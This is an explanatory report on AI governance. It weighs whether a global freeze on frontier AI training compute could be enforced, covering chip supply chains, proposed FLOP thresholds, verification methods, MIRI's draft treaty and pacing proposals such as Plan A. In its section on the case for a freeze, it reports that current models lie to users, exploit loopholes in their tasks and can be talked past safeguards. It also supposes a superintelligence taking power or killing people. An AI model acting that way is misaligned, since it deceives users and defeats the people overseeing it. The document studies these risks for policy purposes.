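# Whether a freeze on frontier AI computing can be enforced, and how it weighs against other catastrophic risks

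## What a compute freeze is and what it would have to control

A compute freeze is a proposed rule that would forbid anyone, in any country, to train artificial intelligence (AI) models with more than a set amount of computing power, or "compute". Compute can be measured as a stock of chips or as the number of operations a task uses. Governments would enforce the rule by controlling the specialised chips that such training needs. Most people who want a freeze fear superintelligence, meaning AI substantially better than humans at all cognitive tasks, and think that nobody yet knows how to build it safely. No government has adopted such a rule, but the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit, has produced a detailed draft. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) sets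 out, article by article, a treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China.

### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. It consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output. To train a model, developers start with random values and run a program that feeds the model enormous amounts of text and other data, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. The first stage of training, called pre-training, produces general ability. Later stages, called post-training, adapt the model with chosen examples or with practice tasks that a program scores. Inference is running the finished model to get answers or work from it, and it does not change the parameters.

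The unit for both activities is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on a computer. A common rule of thumb for training language models is six FLOP per parameter for each piece of text in the training data, so a model with 100 billion parameters and 10 trillion pieces of text takes about 6 × 10^24 FLOP (6 followed by 24 zeros). Scher and colleagues estimate that the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took 3 × 10^24 FLOP to train and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B about 5 × 10^24, and they counted between 50 and 100 models above 10^24 by mid-2025.

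Ordinary processors are far too slow to train frontier AI models. AI chips perform huge numbers of simple operations side by side, and developers install them by the thousand in data centres, with fast links so that they can work on one model together. The usual yardstick is Nvidia's H100, which can reach 989 trillion operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic (the number of bits determines how precisely the chip stores each number). A training run gets only part of that speed because chips spend time waiting for data from memory and from one another. To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. MIRI's draft uses 16-bit speeds for the conversion and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a public dataset, uses 8-bit speeds, but the choice seldom changes the result much.

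A model's capability depends on compute, algorithms and data. More compute lets a developer train a larger model on more data, better algorithms get more out of each operation, and the data limit what the model can learn. A cap on compute therefore leaves developers free to improve their algorithms and data, and a fixed cap will permit more capable models as methods improve. For this reason the MIRI draft would also prohibit some AI research.

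Compute is still the input that governments could most easily control. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* gives five reasons: frontier models need it, large amounts are hard to hide, an authority can withhold it, anyone can measure it, and few companies make or own it. Algorithms and data lack several of these properties, mainly because anyone can copy them. Developers can also estimate how many FLOP a training run will use before it starts. Scher and colleagues would rather limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training.

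### Who makes the chips

Five companies design most of the world's AI chips: Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD in the United States, and Huawei in China. The American designers depend on a short chain of manufacturers. The first is ASML, a Dutch company and the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that print the finest circuits onto silicon (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). TSMC of Taiwan then fabricates the logic chips, which do the arithmetic. The research group Epoch AI estimates that TSMC does about 90 per cent of the world's advanced fabrication.

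A logic chip is of little use for AI without high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of memory chips placed beside it that supply data fast enough to keep the arithmetic going. Three firms make this memory. In the second quarter of 2026, SK Hynix took about 50 per cent of the revenue, Samsung 33 and Micron 18, according to EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (the shares sum to 101 because of rounding). The last difficult step is advanced packaging, which joins logic and memory on a thin layer of silicon. TSMC controls essentially all of the capacity for the packaging method used in today's leading chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components*.

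These stages differ in how much other industries depend on them. By one of Epoch AI's estimates, the four American designers used more than 90 per cent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 per cent of its advanced logic. *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), also from Epoch AI, gives a lower figure for packaging, 80 to 85 per cent. Phones, personal computers and network equipment use most of the remaining logic. An authority could therefore slow AI chip production by restricting packaging or memory, with little damage to other electronics, while restricting advanced logic fabrication would affect those products too.

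During 2025, Huawei overtook Nvidia as the leading source of AI computing power in China, at least by rated speed, after tighter American export controls interrupted Nvidia's official sales there. Controlling Nvidia and its suppliers is therefore no longer enough to control China's supply, which is one reason MIRI's draft makes China a founding party.

### Who holds them

At the end of 2025 the world had AI chips equivalent to roughly 20 million H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten, using Epoch AI's data, give the total as 20.2 million chips. But that number fits a count of H100-equivalents, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google owns about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total. Such estimates are rough, and those for individual chip types are typically uncertain by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction, according to Epoch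 AI's *AI Chip Sales*. The stock tripled during 2025, so by December 2026 it is probably much larger.

Ownership is concentrated and becoming more so. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together held 71 per cent at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies held just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips or any computing power they rent abroad.

The companies that use AI chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they run on and rent the rest from cloud companies. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents in December 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's frontier laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. Together they were using about three-tenths of the world stock. The rest served other cloud customers,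 smaller developers and recommendation systems, among other uses, so a regulator who watched only these five laboratories would miss most of the chips.

### What a rule could freeze

The most direct target is the size of a training run, measured in total FLOP. MIRI's draft would ban new training runs above 10^24 FLOP. It would also ban post-training of existing models above 10^23 FLOP, because many models already exceed the first limit and anyone can download some of them. Permitted runs above 10^22 FLOP would need advance approval and monitoring. Inference on existing models could continue.

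A rule can also limit the size of a chip cluster. Under the same draft, any group of chips with more than 16 H100-equivalents, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to sit in a monitored facility. The two limits are connected because the size of a run is speed multiplied by time. Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. At 40 per cent of that peak, a run of 10^24 FLOP would take about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate two years by making an assumption more favourable to a violator, 8-bit arithmetic at half of peak speed. Either way, others may have surpassed the model by the time its training ends.

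This is why a limit on clusters can stand in for a limit on training. An inspector can count chips in a building without reading anyone's code. A cluster limit works less well for post-training, because the same 16 chips would reach the post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP much sooner, in six months or, on the faster assumption, about ten weeks. It also fails if someone links many small clusters, so the draft treats chips as one cluster if they share a site, have links between machines above 25 gigabits per second, or jointly work on a task.

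A third kind of freeze limits chip production. Governments could cap the number of new AI chips, or halt production at any plant where inspectors cannot track the output. That would stop the stock from growing but leave the existing chips in place, which amount to some 20 million H100-equivalents, or by now many more.

The last option is to cap the share of compute that goes to AI research. This is a form of pacing, which aims to slow the arrival of more capable models without stopping it. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI split its compute roughly evenly between inference and R&D in 2025, and most of its research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs. A limit on the size of single runs could leave much of that experimental work untouched. A cap on the research share would cover it, but the authorities would have to know what the chips were doing hour by hour.

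Proposed limits on training compute differ by a factor of a thousand. Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers from four proposals: MIRI's draft; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by Al Ramiah and colleagues connected to the campaign group PauseAI; *A Narrow Path* (2025), by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human* (2025), by the physicist Anthony Aguirre. Existing laws use thresholds of similar size to impose milder requirements. Under the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP counts as a possible systemic risk, and its developer must assess and reduce the dangers. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires transparency from developers of models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP.

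| Proposal or law | Bans training above (FLOP) | Requires approval, monitoring or other duties above (FLOP) | H100s that would reach the ban in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 | 10^22 | about 80 |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | none given | about 800 |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 80,000 |
| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | about 80,000 |
| EU AI Act | no ban | 10^25 | – |
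| California SB 53 | no ban | 10^26 | – |

The last column is calculated at the same 40 per cent of peak 16-bit speed as the example above. A low ceiling leaves more room for misjudging which models are dangerous and for later improvements in algorithms, but it requires the authorities to find clusters that would fit in a small room. With a ceiling of 10^27, they could ignore everything below tens of thousands of chips, but they would be permitting runs hundreds of times larger than DeepSeek-V3's.

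Miotti and colleagues also limit processing speed to 10^19 operations per second, roughly 10,000 H100s, and Aguirre limits it to 10^20, roughly 100,000 H100s. At 40 per cent of the permitted speed, a system at Miotti and colleagues' limit would need about eight years to complete a run of 10^27 FLOP. A system at Aguirre's limit would need less than ten months, so his speed limit does much less to reinforce his training limit.

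### The three tasks of enforcement

Wherever enough chips exist to break the rule, someone has to be watching them. From this principle Koopmanschap and Barten derive three tasks.

Governments must find the chips that already exist. MIRI's draft would give each country 120 days to list its clusters above the 16-chip limit and move them into declared facilities, with inspectors from other countries observing. Sales records, electricity use, satellite images and informants would help to expose clusters a country left off its list. Scher and colleagues argue that old chips matter even though new ones quickly outnumber them, because the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. The arithmetic supports this. One ten-thousandth of the 2025 stock is about 2,000 H100-equivalents. In a single cluster, at the speed used above, these could finish a 10^24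 FLOP training run in about 15 days. If the ceiling were 10^27 FLOP, the same cluster would need about 40 years to reach it.

New chips need tracking from the factory onwards. The short supply chain helps, since inspectors at a limited number of plants could register each chip during fabrication and follow it through packaging and assembly to the data centre. Under the MIRI draft, an owner would have to announce any later transfer 14 days ahead. If this tracking worked perfectly, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only at the start of the agreement, because no more could go missing after that. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres, partly because developers are getting better at running several sites as one.

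A freeze would also have to control how known chips are used, because the same H100s can serve a chatbot or train a new model. In one method that Scher and Thiergart describe, a data centre records its jobs, a verifier repeats a sample of them to confirm the records, and the operator shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden run. Another method restricts the connections between groups of chips, leaving enough capacity to send out answers but too little to exchange the updates that training requires. Most such techniques still needed years of development when they wrote. Until the techniques are ready, inspectors would have to be on site, and where even they could not be sure how the chips were being used, the remaining option would be to switch the chips off.

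All three tasks concern what governments can know and physically control. No inspection method can settle how they would respond to a violation, especially one by a powerful state, because that is a political question.

The case for a freeze therefore depends on whether governments can find, track and check enough of the world's AI chips, for long enough, to keep dangerous models from appearing. If they could do so only imperfectly, it also depends on whether the attempt would justify using money, talent and political attention that could otherwise go to preventing nuclear war, pandemics or severe climate change.

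## The case for a freeze before anything else

The strongest supporters of a freeze would devote money, talent and attention to AI before other risks because they think humanity could recover from other catastrophes but not from losing control of a superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI argued this in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI's Technical Governance Team drafted a treaty based on that conclusion. PauseAI also wants a halt, and a team that included one of its members has designed a "pause button" for computing power.

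### Why they would stop so early

A frontier model's goals emerge from training rather than being written by its developers, and researchers can't yet read the finished model closely enough to explain a particular choice or predict how it would act in unfamiliar situations. Scher and colleagues point out that developers already fail at easier versions of the problem. Users can talk models into giving answers the developers tried to prevent, and some models lie to users or exploit loopholes in their tasks. If the same methods produced a superintelligence, its goals would probably differ from ours, and it would be able to act on them. It might kill people deliberately, for instance to stop them building a rival AI, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

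The case for a freeze depends heavily on this step, and the evidence for it is indirect. Misbehaviour in today's models shows that training is imprecise, but not that a far more capable model would take power or that developers couldn't correct the fault along the way. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that they do not fully defend the claim. They argue that success is far from guaranteed and that this is enough to justify their policy.

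Since nobody can predict before training whether a model will be dangerous, Scher and colleagues want the halt to leave a wide safety margin. It also has to come before a dangerous model exists, because afterwards governments would have to police everyone who runs the model as well as everyone who trains one. An AI that could do AI research would shorten the warning further, perhaps taking the field from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months or a few years. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models did not obviously pose this problem, but models have improved a great deal since, so that judgement may no longer hold.

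A halt would have to be global because a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten everyone. The team estimated in 2025 that a pause by the United States alone might gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up. A pause by both countries, without enforcement elsewhere, might gain a couple of years.

The freeze would also have to be long. Scher and colleagues accept that a five-year freeze might reduce the risk substantially, but they would prepare for decades because nobody knows how hard the technical problem is. Some AI companies hope to shorten the work by having AI systems do the safety research. Scher and colleagues reply that early systems may be too weak to solve the problem, and that systems strong enough may already be too dangerous to trust.

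### The 10 per cent argument

Scher and colleagues offer a second argument for the same policy to readers who find Yudkowsky and Soares too pessimistic. They write that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 per cent, and argue that even this is far more than governments accept elsewhere. (Some of the estimates they cite concern "catastrophic" or "extremely bad" outcomes, a wider category than extinction.) Regulators in the nuclear industry and many other fields, they say, impose strict precautions against risks that are hundreds of times less likely and would kill millions of times fewer people. In round numbers, those risks have less than one chance in a thousand of killing a few thousand people.

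The comparison is loose because engineers can estimate many industrial risks from past failures, while the 10 per cent is a judgement about something nobody has built. But even if the true figure were 1 per cent, the risk would still be far above those limits.

The argument that the risk is intolerable doesn't by itself show that a freeze is the right remedy. A nuclear regulator who refuses a licence removes the risk from that reactor, but a government that stops its own AI companies removes little of the risk if others carry on, and it gives up whatever good those companies would have done. The case for a freeze therefore also requires that it would lower the risk by more than the alternatives would.

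### Why superintelligence comes first

Scher and colleagues at MIRI acknowledge other dangers from AI, including economies destabilised by rapid automation, wars set off by weapons that undermine nuclear deterrence, terrorists with new biological weapons, and governments that use AI for surveillance and repression. They think humanity would probably survive all of these, but that losing control to a superintelligence would leave nobody to repair the damage. MIRI likewise calls the release of an uncontrolled superintelligence more catastrophic than even nuclear war.

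A halt would, they argue, reduce several of the lesser risks too, so people who doubt the extinction argument could still support one. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda from the same team, compares a halt with three other paths. In a "US national project", Washington races to build superintelligence and uses it to control what other countries may build. "Light touch" leaves development to private companies, much as today. Under "threat of sabotage", great powers keep AI in check by threatening to wreck each other's projects. The team rated the risk of four bad outcomes on each path:

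| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting tyranny or other harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | low | low | low | medium |
| US national project | high | low | high | high |
| Light touch | high | high | medium | medium |
| Threat of sabotage | medium | low | high | medium |

These are the team's judgements, not calculations, and they assume the halt works. The agenda also lists the drawbacks of a halt: it would be difficult to implement, it would delay the benefits of AI, and it is "not a complete strategy", since someone would eventually have to decide how to resume.

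### What the agreement would require

The draft by Scher and colleagues would have the United States and China form an Executive Council, which could admit other countries later. Each member could veto any decision of the technical body beneath the council. In an emergency, the head of that body could immediately tighten the limits on training, cluster size or research, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it.

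For a training run between the monitoring limit of 10^22 FLOP and the ban at 10^24, a developer would have to hand over the code, give supervised access to the data, and estimate the compute in advance. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and approve the run in writing. The developer could use only methods from an approved list, and the technical body could examine the partly trained model and suspend the run. The body could also exempt safe, specialised projects, such as medical tools or self-driving cars, even above 10^24 FLOP.

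Owners of more than 16 H100-equivalents would keep their chips but have to accept monitoring. Large data centres could stay where they are and admit inspectors. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a monitored site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Each government would update its register of chips every 90 days. The council could also cap yearly production, so that no country could build up a surplus of chips and then leave the agreement.

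Members could easily buy AI chips from one another. Sales of chip-making equipment would need the council's unanimous consent, because a factory can keep supplying a country with chips for many years after that country withdraws. Non-members would normally be unable to buy either.

The most unusual articles restrict research. Scher and colleagues would limit work on making general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train, on better AI chips, and on methods for training across scattered sites. They admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea, but they propose it because the compute needed to reach a given capability has been falling about threefold a year. At that pace, 16 chips could soon do what now takes 50. If this continued, ordinary home computers would eventually become dangerous, and Scher and colleagues do not want governments to monitor those. Research on particular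 applications, such as drug discovery, would remain legal. Each country would police its own researchers, with interviews and resident auditors from the United States and China as a check.

To catch cheating, the United States and China would each keep using their own intelligence services, and all members would protect whistleblowers and offer them asylum. A member could also request a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site. If the council agreed, the host would have 24 hours to let inspectors in, though no country would have to accept more than 20 such visits a year. But the council decides by consensus, so either China or the United States could block an inspection of its own territory. The other would then have only its own intelligence and what it could infer from the refusal.

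A country accused of a breach would have five days to explain itself. If the council found a violation, it could demand closer monitoring or the surrender of chips, and it could call for sanctions. Beyond that, members could sabotage or seize the hardware, with military strikes as a last resort.

The agreement has no end date. A country could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would first have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters and its advanced chip-making equipment, and other members could still act against it if it then pursued superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest lifting the restrictions once researchers have a several-year record of solving AI control problems and broadly agree that their methods would work on a superintelligence. Scher and colleagues would also want strong protection against misuse and a single, internationally monitored project to take development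 further.

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a parallel text on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, keeps the same limits on compute but distributes power more widely. A new UN-style agency would answer to a 15-member council made up of the Security Council's five permanent members and ten elected members. A simple majority could order a challenge inspection, so no single member could veto one. It is unclear whether the United States or China would sign on those terms.

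### What its authors concede

The first concession, made by Scher and colleagues, is that neither the American nor the Chinese government was worried enough in 2025 to agree to a halt. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) answers that policies often lack support until an event changes people's minds, and suggests that a near miss, a public campaign or better-informed officials could bring this about. A memo that MIRI updated in October 2026 collects official statements to show that Beijing has signalled willingness to discuss global AI governance since at least 2017, though that falls far short of willingness to halt.

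MIRI's writers differ on what to do in the meantime. The *Summary* describes a gradual route that starts with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, proceeds to hotlines and advance notice of large training runs, and ends with negotiated limits. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* asks countries only to build an "off switch", meaning the laws, institutions and equipment they would need to halt later if they chose to. But the annotations to the book's treaty advise against smaller first steps, on the grounds that the situation is already out of hand and may not become clearer in time.

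A freeze would have considerable drawbacks even if everything went to plan. The world would miss out on useful AI, the United States would give up its lead, and industry and financial markets would take losses. Inspectors might leak secrets. Governments could abuse the power to track researchers and concentrate chips, although Scher and colleagues consider this less dangerous than letting perhaps one to ten people control the first superintelligence.

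They are also frank about the design's limits. Their thresholds are "best guesses", and the treaties they cite as precedents show that such mechanisms are feasible, but not that they would work here. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on an earlier version of the proposal, Scher (2025) acknowledged that inspectors would struggle to tell harmless uses of AI from dangerous ones. And because the agreement leaves existing chips in place, a country that openly broke it could move fast. Destroying the chips and closing the factories might extend the time it needed to a decade or more, but people would lose the AI services they already use.

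The plan also becomes less likely to work the longer governments wait. Scher and colleagues thought it would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it in November 2025, but the stock of chips has since grown and AI methods have improved. An entirely new approach to AI that needed little compute could make the plan ineffective.

### Starting without everyone

If one reckless project is enough to kill everyone, a treaty that leaves some countries out seems worse than no treaty, because only the careful developers would stop. MIRI partly agrees. It says that a pause cannot remove the danger completely without worldwide coverage, and that partial adoption could leave the least cautious developers in the lead. Countries outside the treaty could also attract researchers, host secret work for members, or undercut firms that bear the cost of compliance.

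It replies that most outsiders would lack the hardware to get far. Because a few firms in a few countries control each step of chip-making, a coalition of the United States, China and their close allies could make it nearly impossible for anyone else to produce the best AI chips. Chips already outside the coalition would wear out or become obsolete. Members could not rent chips to outsiders for banned training, and their citizens could not fund, teach or otherwise assist banned research abroad.

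The coalition would then try to recruit other countries. Members would get access to shared computing power, and poorer members would also get technical help and a discount on the cost of monitoring. Countries that stayed out would get no chips and would face import bans on AI services and possibly sanctions. The founders would bear most of the expense in the early years, when a few members would have to monitor many outsiders.

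This argument is stronger than it first appears, but also narrower. MIRI's "partial" coalition already includes both superpowers and the other countries that hold large numbers of advanced chips. The argument gives little support to a freeze by a handful of willing states, or by the West without China, where Huawei already supplies much of the computing power. Even the full coalition would only gain time, since outsiders could keep improving their algorithms. MIRI thinks a country with few chips would need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage that way.

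The reply also relies on nuclear history, where the record is mixed. MIRI cites the sanctions against North Korea and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear programme as examples of how countries can respond to a state that pursues a forbidden technology. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite the sanctions. Although the world has lived with that failure, by MIRI's own account it could not do the same if a ban on AI development failed in this way.

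### The pause button

*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) starts with a broader set of fears, including mass disinformation, cyberattacks and the permanent loss of human control. It takes most of its mechanisms from earlier MIRI work, but describes a temporary halt rather than one that might last decades, and would rely more on the chips themselves to enforce it.

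In the most ambitious version, manufacturers would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a small supervising processor. The processor would count the operations that went into a model and pass the total along as a digital receipt whenever partial results moved to another chip. Adding up the receipts would give the FLOP used for the whole training run, and the hardware would stop before the run exceeded its limit. A simpler scheme, offline licensing, would let each chip perform a set number of operations before its owner needed a new licence, which the authorities could refuse. A government could then stop chips after their sale, even those with no internet connection.

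The sealed processors do not exist yet and would take several years to develop. Firmware, the built-in software that runs a chip, could support licensing within about a year, but a well-resourced owner might tamper with it or forge a licence. A cap on each device could also fail if someone split a large run into many small ones. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit all of this and add that new training methods are making another of their tools, limits on the connections between chips, less effective. MIRI's draft also includes on-chip controls but does not depend on them at the start.

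The pause button would include a system of records and permits for the hardware. Factories would report what they produce, a registry would track each chip from owner to owner, and cloud companies would check the identity and purpose of large customers, much as banks do. Governments would set production quotas for AI chips, as the US Drug Enforcement Administration does for controlled medicines. MIRI's council could also cap production, but quotas are central to the pause button.

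The largest difference is that the pause button does not restrict research. Its example of an initial ceiling is 10^25 FLOP, ten times MIRI's limit. An expert panel would lower the ceiling as algorithms improve, which would be evident when a new model matched an older one's performance with less compute. This approach spares scientists a good deal of intrusion, but the ceiling would always lag behind algorithmic progress. To offset the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, it would have to fall to MIRI's 10^24 in about two years and to 10^23 about two years after that. By then inspectors would be looking for clusters a hundredth of the original size.

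## The case for slowing development instead of freezing it

Another group shares much of MIRI's fear of superintelligence but would slow AI development rather than stop it. Governments would limit the work that makes AI more capable, but companies could keep running their models for customers and, under supervision, training new ones. Supporters expect less resistance to such limits than to a ban, because companies would keep most of their revenue and the public would keep its AI services. They also think the first limits could take effect within months, without waiting for a treaty.

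The fullest version of this position comes from the AI Futures Project, a research group known for *AI 2027*, its forecast of a rapid race to superintelligence. In July 2026 it published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China jointly delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group calls the scenario a recommendation, not a prediction.

### How Plan A would work

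Under Plan A, the two governments would jointly monitor nearly all AI chips. Inspectors would tap the optical cables in data centres to read the models' inputs and outputs, and AI companies would have to publish their research. Companies could still build data centres and train more capable models under this supervision. When AI reached roughly the level of the best humans, the governments would pause further progress to give researchers time to learn how to control anything stronger. Existing models would keep running during the pause, and the stock of chips would keep growing.

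Each side would also have to put its data centres where the other could disable them. If China broke the agreement, the United States could knock out its computing power, but China could do the same in return. The scenario calls this mutually assured compute destruction, after the nuclear doctrine.

Whereas MIRI's treaty would apply its ceiling on training from the start, Plan A would let AI become far more capable before the pause.

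### Why its authors would not simply halt

In *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project favour advancing when it is safe to do so, largely because capable AI systems could then help people use the extra time for safety research and improving institutions. A halt at today's level would forgo that help. But they do not reject a full halt. Replying to a critic, one of them called MIRI's approach, which they label Plan S, a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

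Some supporters of a halt would use the decades it provided to raise human intelligence. The same author doubted that the technology to do this could reach most people in under 30 years, and pointed out that the world might become less prepared for superintelligence in the meantime. Another participant in the discussion said the authors had a further reason: they expect any slowdown treaty to break down eventually, so safety research has to get ahead while the treaty lasts.

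If they are right about that, though, the growing stock of chips becomes a danger. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* calculates what would happen if the deal collapsed after companies had spent years adding chips. Total compute would be about 100 times larger in 2033 than in 2030, and 10,000 times larger by 2040. The AI Futures Project itself estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems build ever better successors, about five times faster. An explosion that would take a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

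One contributor to the scenario would reverse its priorities by restricting the supply of chips and letting algorithms improve. The contributor thinks this alone could gain 15 to 30 years in many cases. It would also leave less unused hardware if the agreement failed, but governments would have to suppress an industry that Plan A lets grow.

### Who would decide what to forbid

A critical essay, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, objects that the plan explains how the two countries would watch and deter each other but not how they would settle a disagreement. Its main example comes from the scenario itself, in which a Chinese company finds early signs in 2031 that it could build a model that keeps learning on the job. Safety checks depend on studying a model before release, and this one would change afterwards. Chinese regulators want to allow the work and American regulators want to ban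 it. The two presidents threaten each other, bargain, and finally agree to ban it in both countries. In general, countries forbid whatever most of them consider unsafe, weighting each country's opinion by its bargaining power.

The essay's author thinks governments would hesitate to sign on those terms. Each would be giving its main rival the power to wreck a large part of its economy, without knowing what procedure would apply before the rival used that power. There is also little reason to expect decisions weighted by bargaining power to be wise. A tie-breaking rule would be hard to agree on, since one that suited Washington would probably not suit Beijing.

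One of the scenario's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose and would gladly adopt a better design. The author argued that even without one, open research and mutual deterrence would improve on the present situation, and governments could handle disputes case by case. The critic answered that nuclear deterrence works partly because radar can detect a missile launch. Dangerous AI progress gives no such signal, so governments would have to act on the judgement of experts who often disagree.

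The author's reply reasonably defends Plan A as better than no agreement, but it doesn't explain why either government would accept the risk. MIRI's draft, by contrast, includes a decision procedure under which its council decides by consensus.

The same critic is alarmed by the surveillance, because if the whole economy came to run on AI, governments that could read the AI traffic could read almost everything. Plan A sets aside computing power equal to 100,000 H100s, worldwide, for consumer services that keep no record of what users type. It allows up to 100 billion H100-equivalents, a million times as much, without that protection. The author replied that the plan would still work if a much larger share of computing had the protection, and that most other plans, except possibly a full halt, would be worse for privacy.

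### Starting with American companies

Pacing gained support from inside the industry in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of frontier AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) (count from Nolan (2026), *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help*). They warned that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that progress could then become too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. No company or country wants to slow down alone, so the signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down together. They included Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, and Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic.

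As the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the letter's signatories asked for preparation rather than an immediate slowdown. The letter is good evidence that many insiders take the danger seriously, but we can't tell from it how many of them would support a particular limit on their own employer.

A week later Lifland and colleagues offered four ways for the United States to begin by itself:

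- Companies could temporarily stop improving their models and spend all their compute on serving customers.
- They could spend at least 70 per cent on customers and 25 per cent on safety research. They would have to publish almost all the code and results of the safety work, which would discourage them from hiding other research there.
- They could use a model in their own AI research only some time, perhaps nine months, after its training ended.
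- Outside assessors could estimate the danger from each company, and the government could set a maximum, for example a 1 per cent existential risk per month. (A company at that limit all year would run a risk of about 11 per cent.)

The team thinks the US government could require pacing today with little preparation. It also expects this to slow China, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to learn from and less valuable algorithms to steal. That might reduce the policy's disadvantages for the United States, but it doesn't guarantee that the country would keep its lead.

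By November the group had settled on a first step, audited disclosure of how companies use their compute. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every other limit depends on it, because a company could otherwise do forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Lifland also warns against delaying only the large training runs, because researchers would keep discovering better methods. Capability could then jump once the runs resumed, and rivals might steal the methods before that.

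*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how AI companies would disclose their use of compute. A company would log every job on its chips, recording the person or account responsible, the type of chip and the hours used, and convert those hours into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. AI systems and human reviewers would then sort the jobs by whether they helped make AI more capable. Safety work that also had this effect would count as capabilities research. The company might publish the totals every two weeks, along with descriptions of, say, 30 randomly chosen projects that it had not counted as capabilities research. An independent auditor would check the report.

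After disclosure would come a cap on capabilities research. Dean and Larsen illustrate the change with a made-up company:

| Use of compute | Before pacing (%) | After pacing (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities research, including customer traffic later used for training | 66 | 20 |
| Serving customers | 19 | 51 |
| Checking for misuse | 4 | 11 |
| Other research, including safety | 4 | 11 |
| Idle | 7 | 7 |

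The company would have more than twice as much compute to earn money with, which helps explain why this kind of limit might meet less opposition than a freeze. The company would also have a strong motive to label capabilities research as something else. Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method could not cope with such mislabelling, but think further checks could keep the error to about 6 per cent.

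Some disclosure has already begun. In September 2026 Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gave figures for how the company allocates its compute, how much of its research is done by AI, and how well it oversees its AI agents. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and verify such figures.

### What a cap on research would gain

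Dean and Larsen roughly estimate that a 15 per cent cap on capabilities research from January 2027 would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. The estimate depends on researchers, human or AI, needing compute to test their ideas. Forecasts of this kind usually treat the speed of software progress as research effort divided by a difficulty that rises with each advance, so less compute for experiments slows progress.

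A simple calculation gives a similar figure. In the example above, a 15 per cent cap would cut the company's capabilities compute to less than a quarter of its former level. If the company's total compute tripled every year, as the world's stock of AI chips did in 2025, the cap would delay its capabilities research by about 16 months. The delay could be shorter if researchers used their remaining chips more efficiently.

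The calculation also shows that a fixed percentage sets the company back only once, after which its research compute grows as quickly as before. Dean and Larsen think a year would most likely be too short to prevent an AI takeover or deal with the other problems of self-improving AI. They would use the time to establish Plan A or MIRI's halt.

An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, *How should you slow down AI progress if it becomes necessary*, also recommends capping the compute that companies use for internal research. It compares this cap with taxes on AI use, bans on new data centres and six-month pauses in training, and finds significant drawbacks in each alternative.

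### California's SB 27

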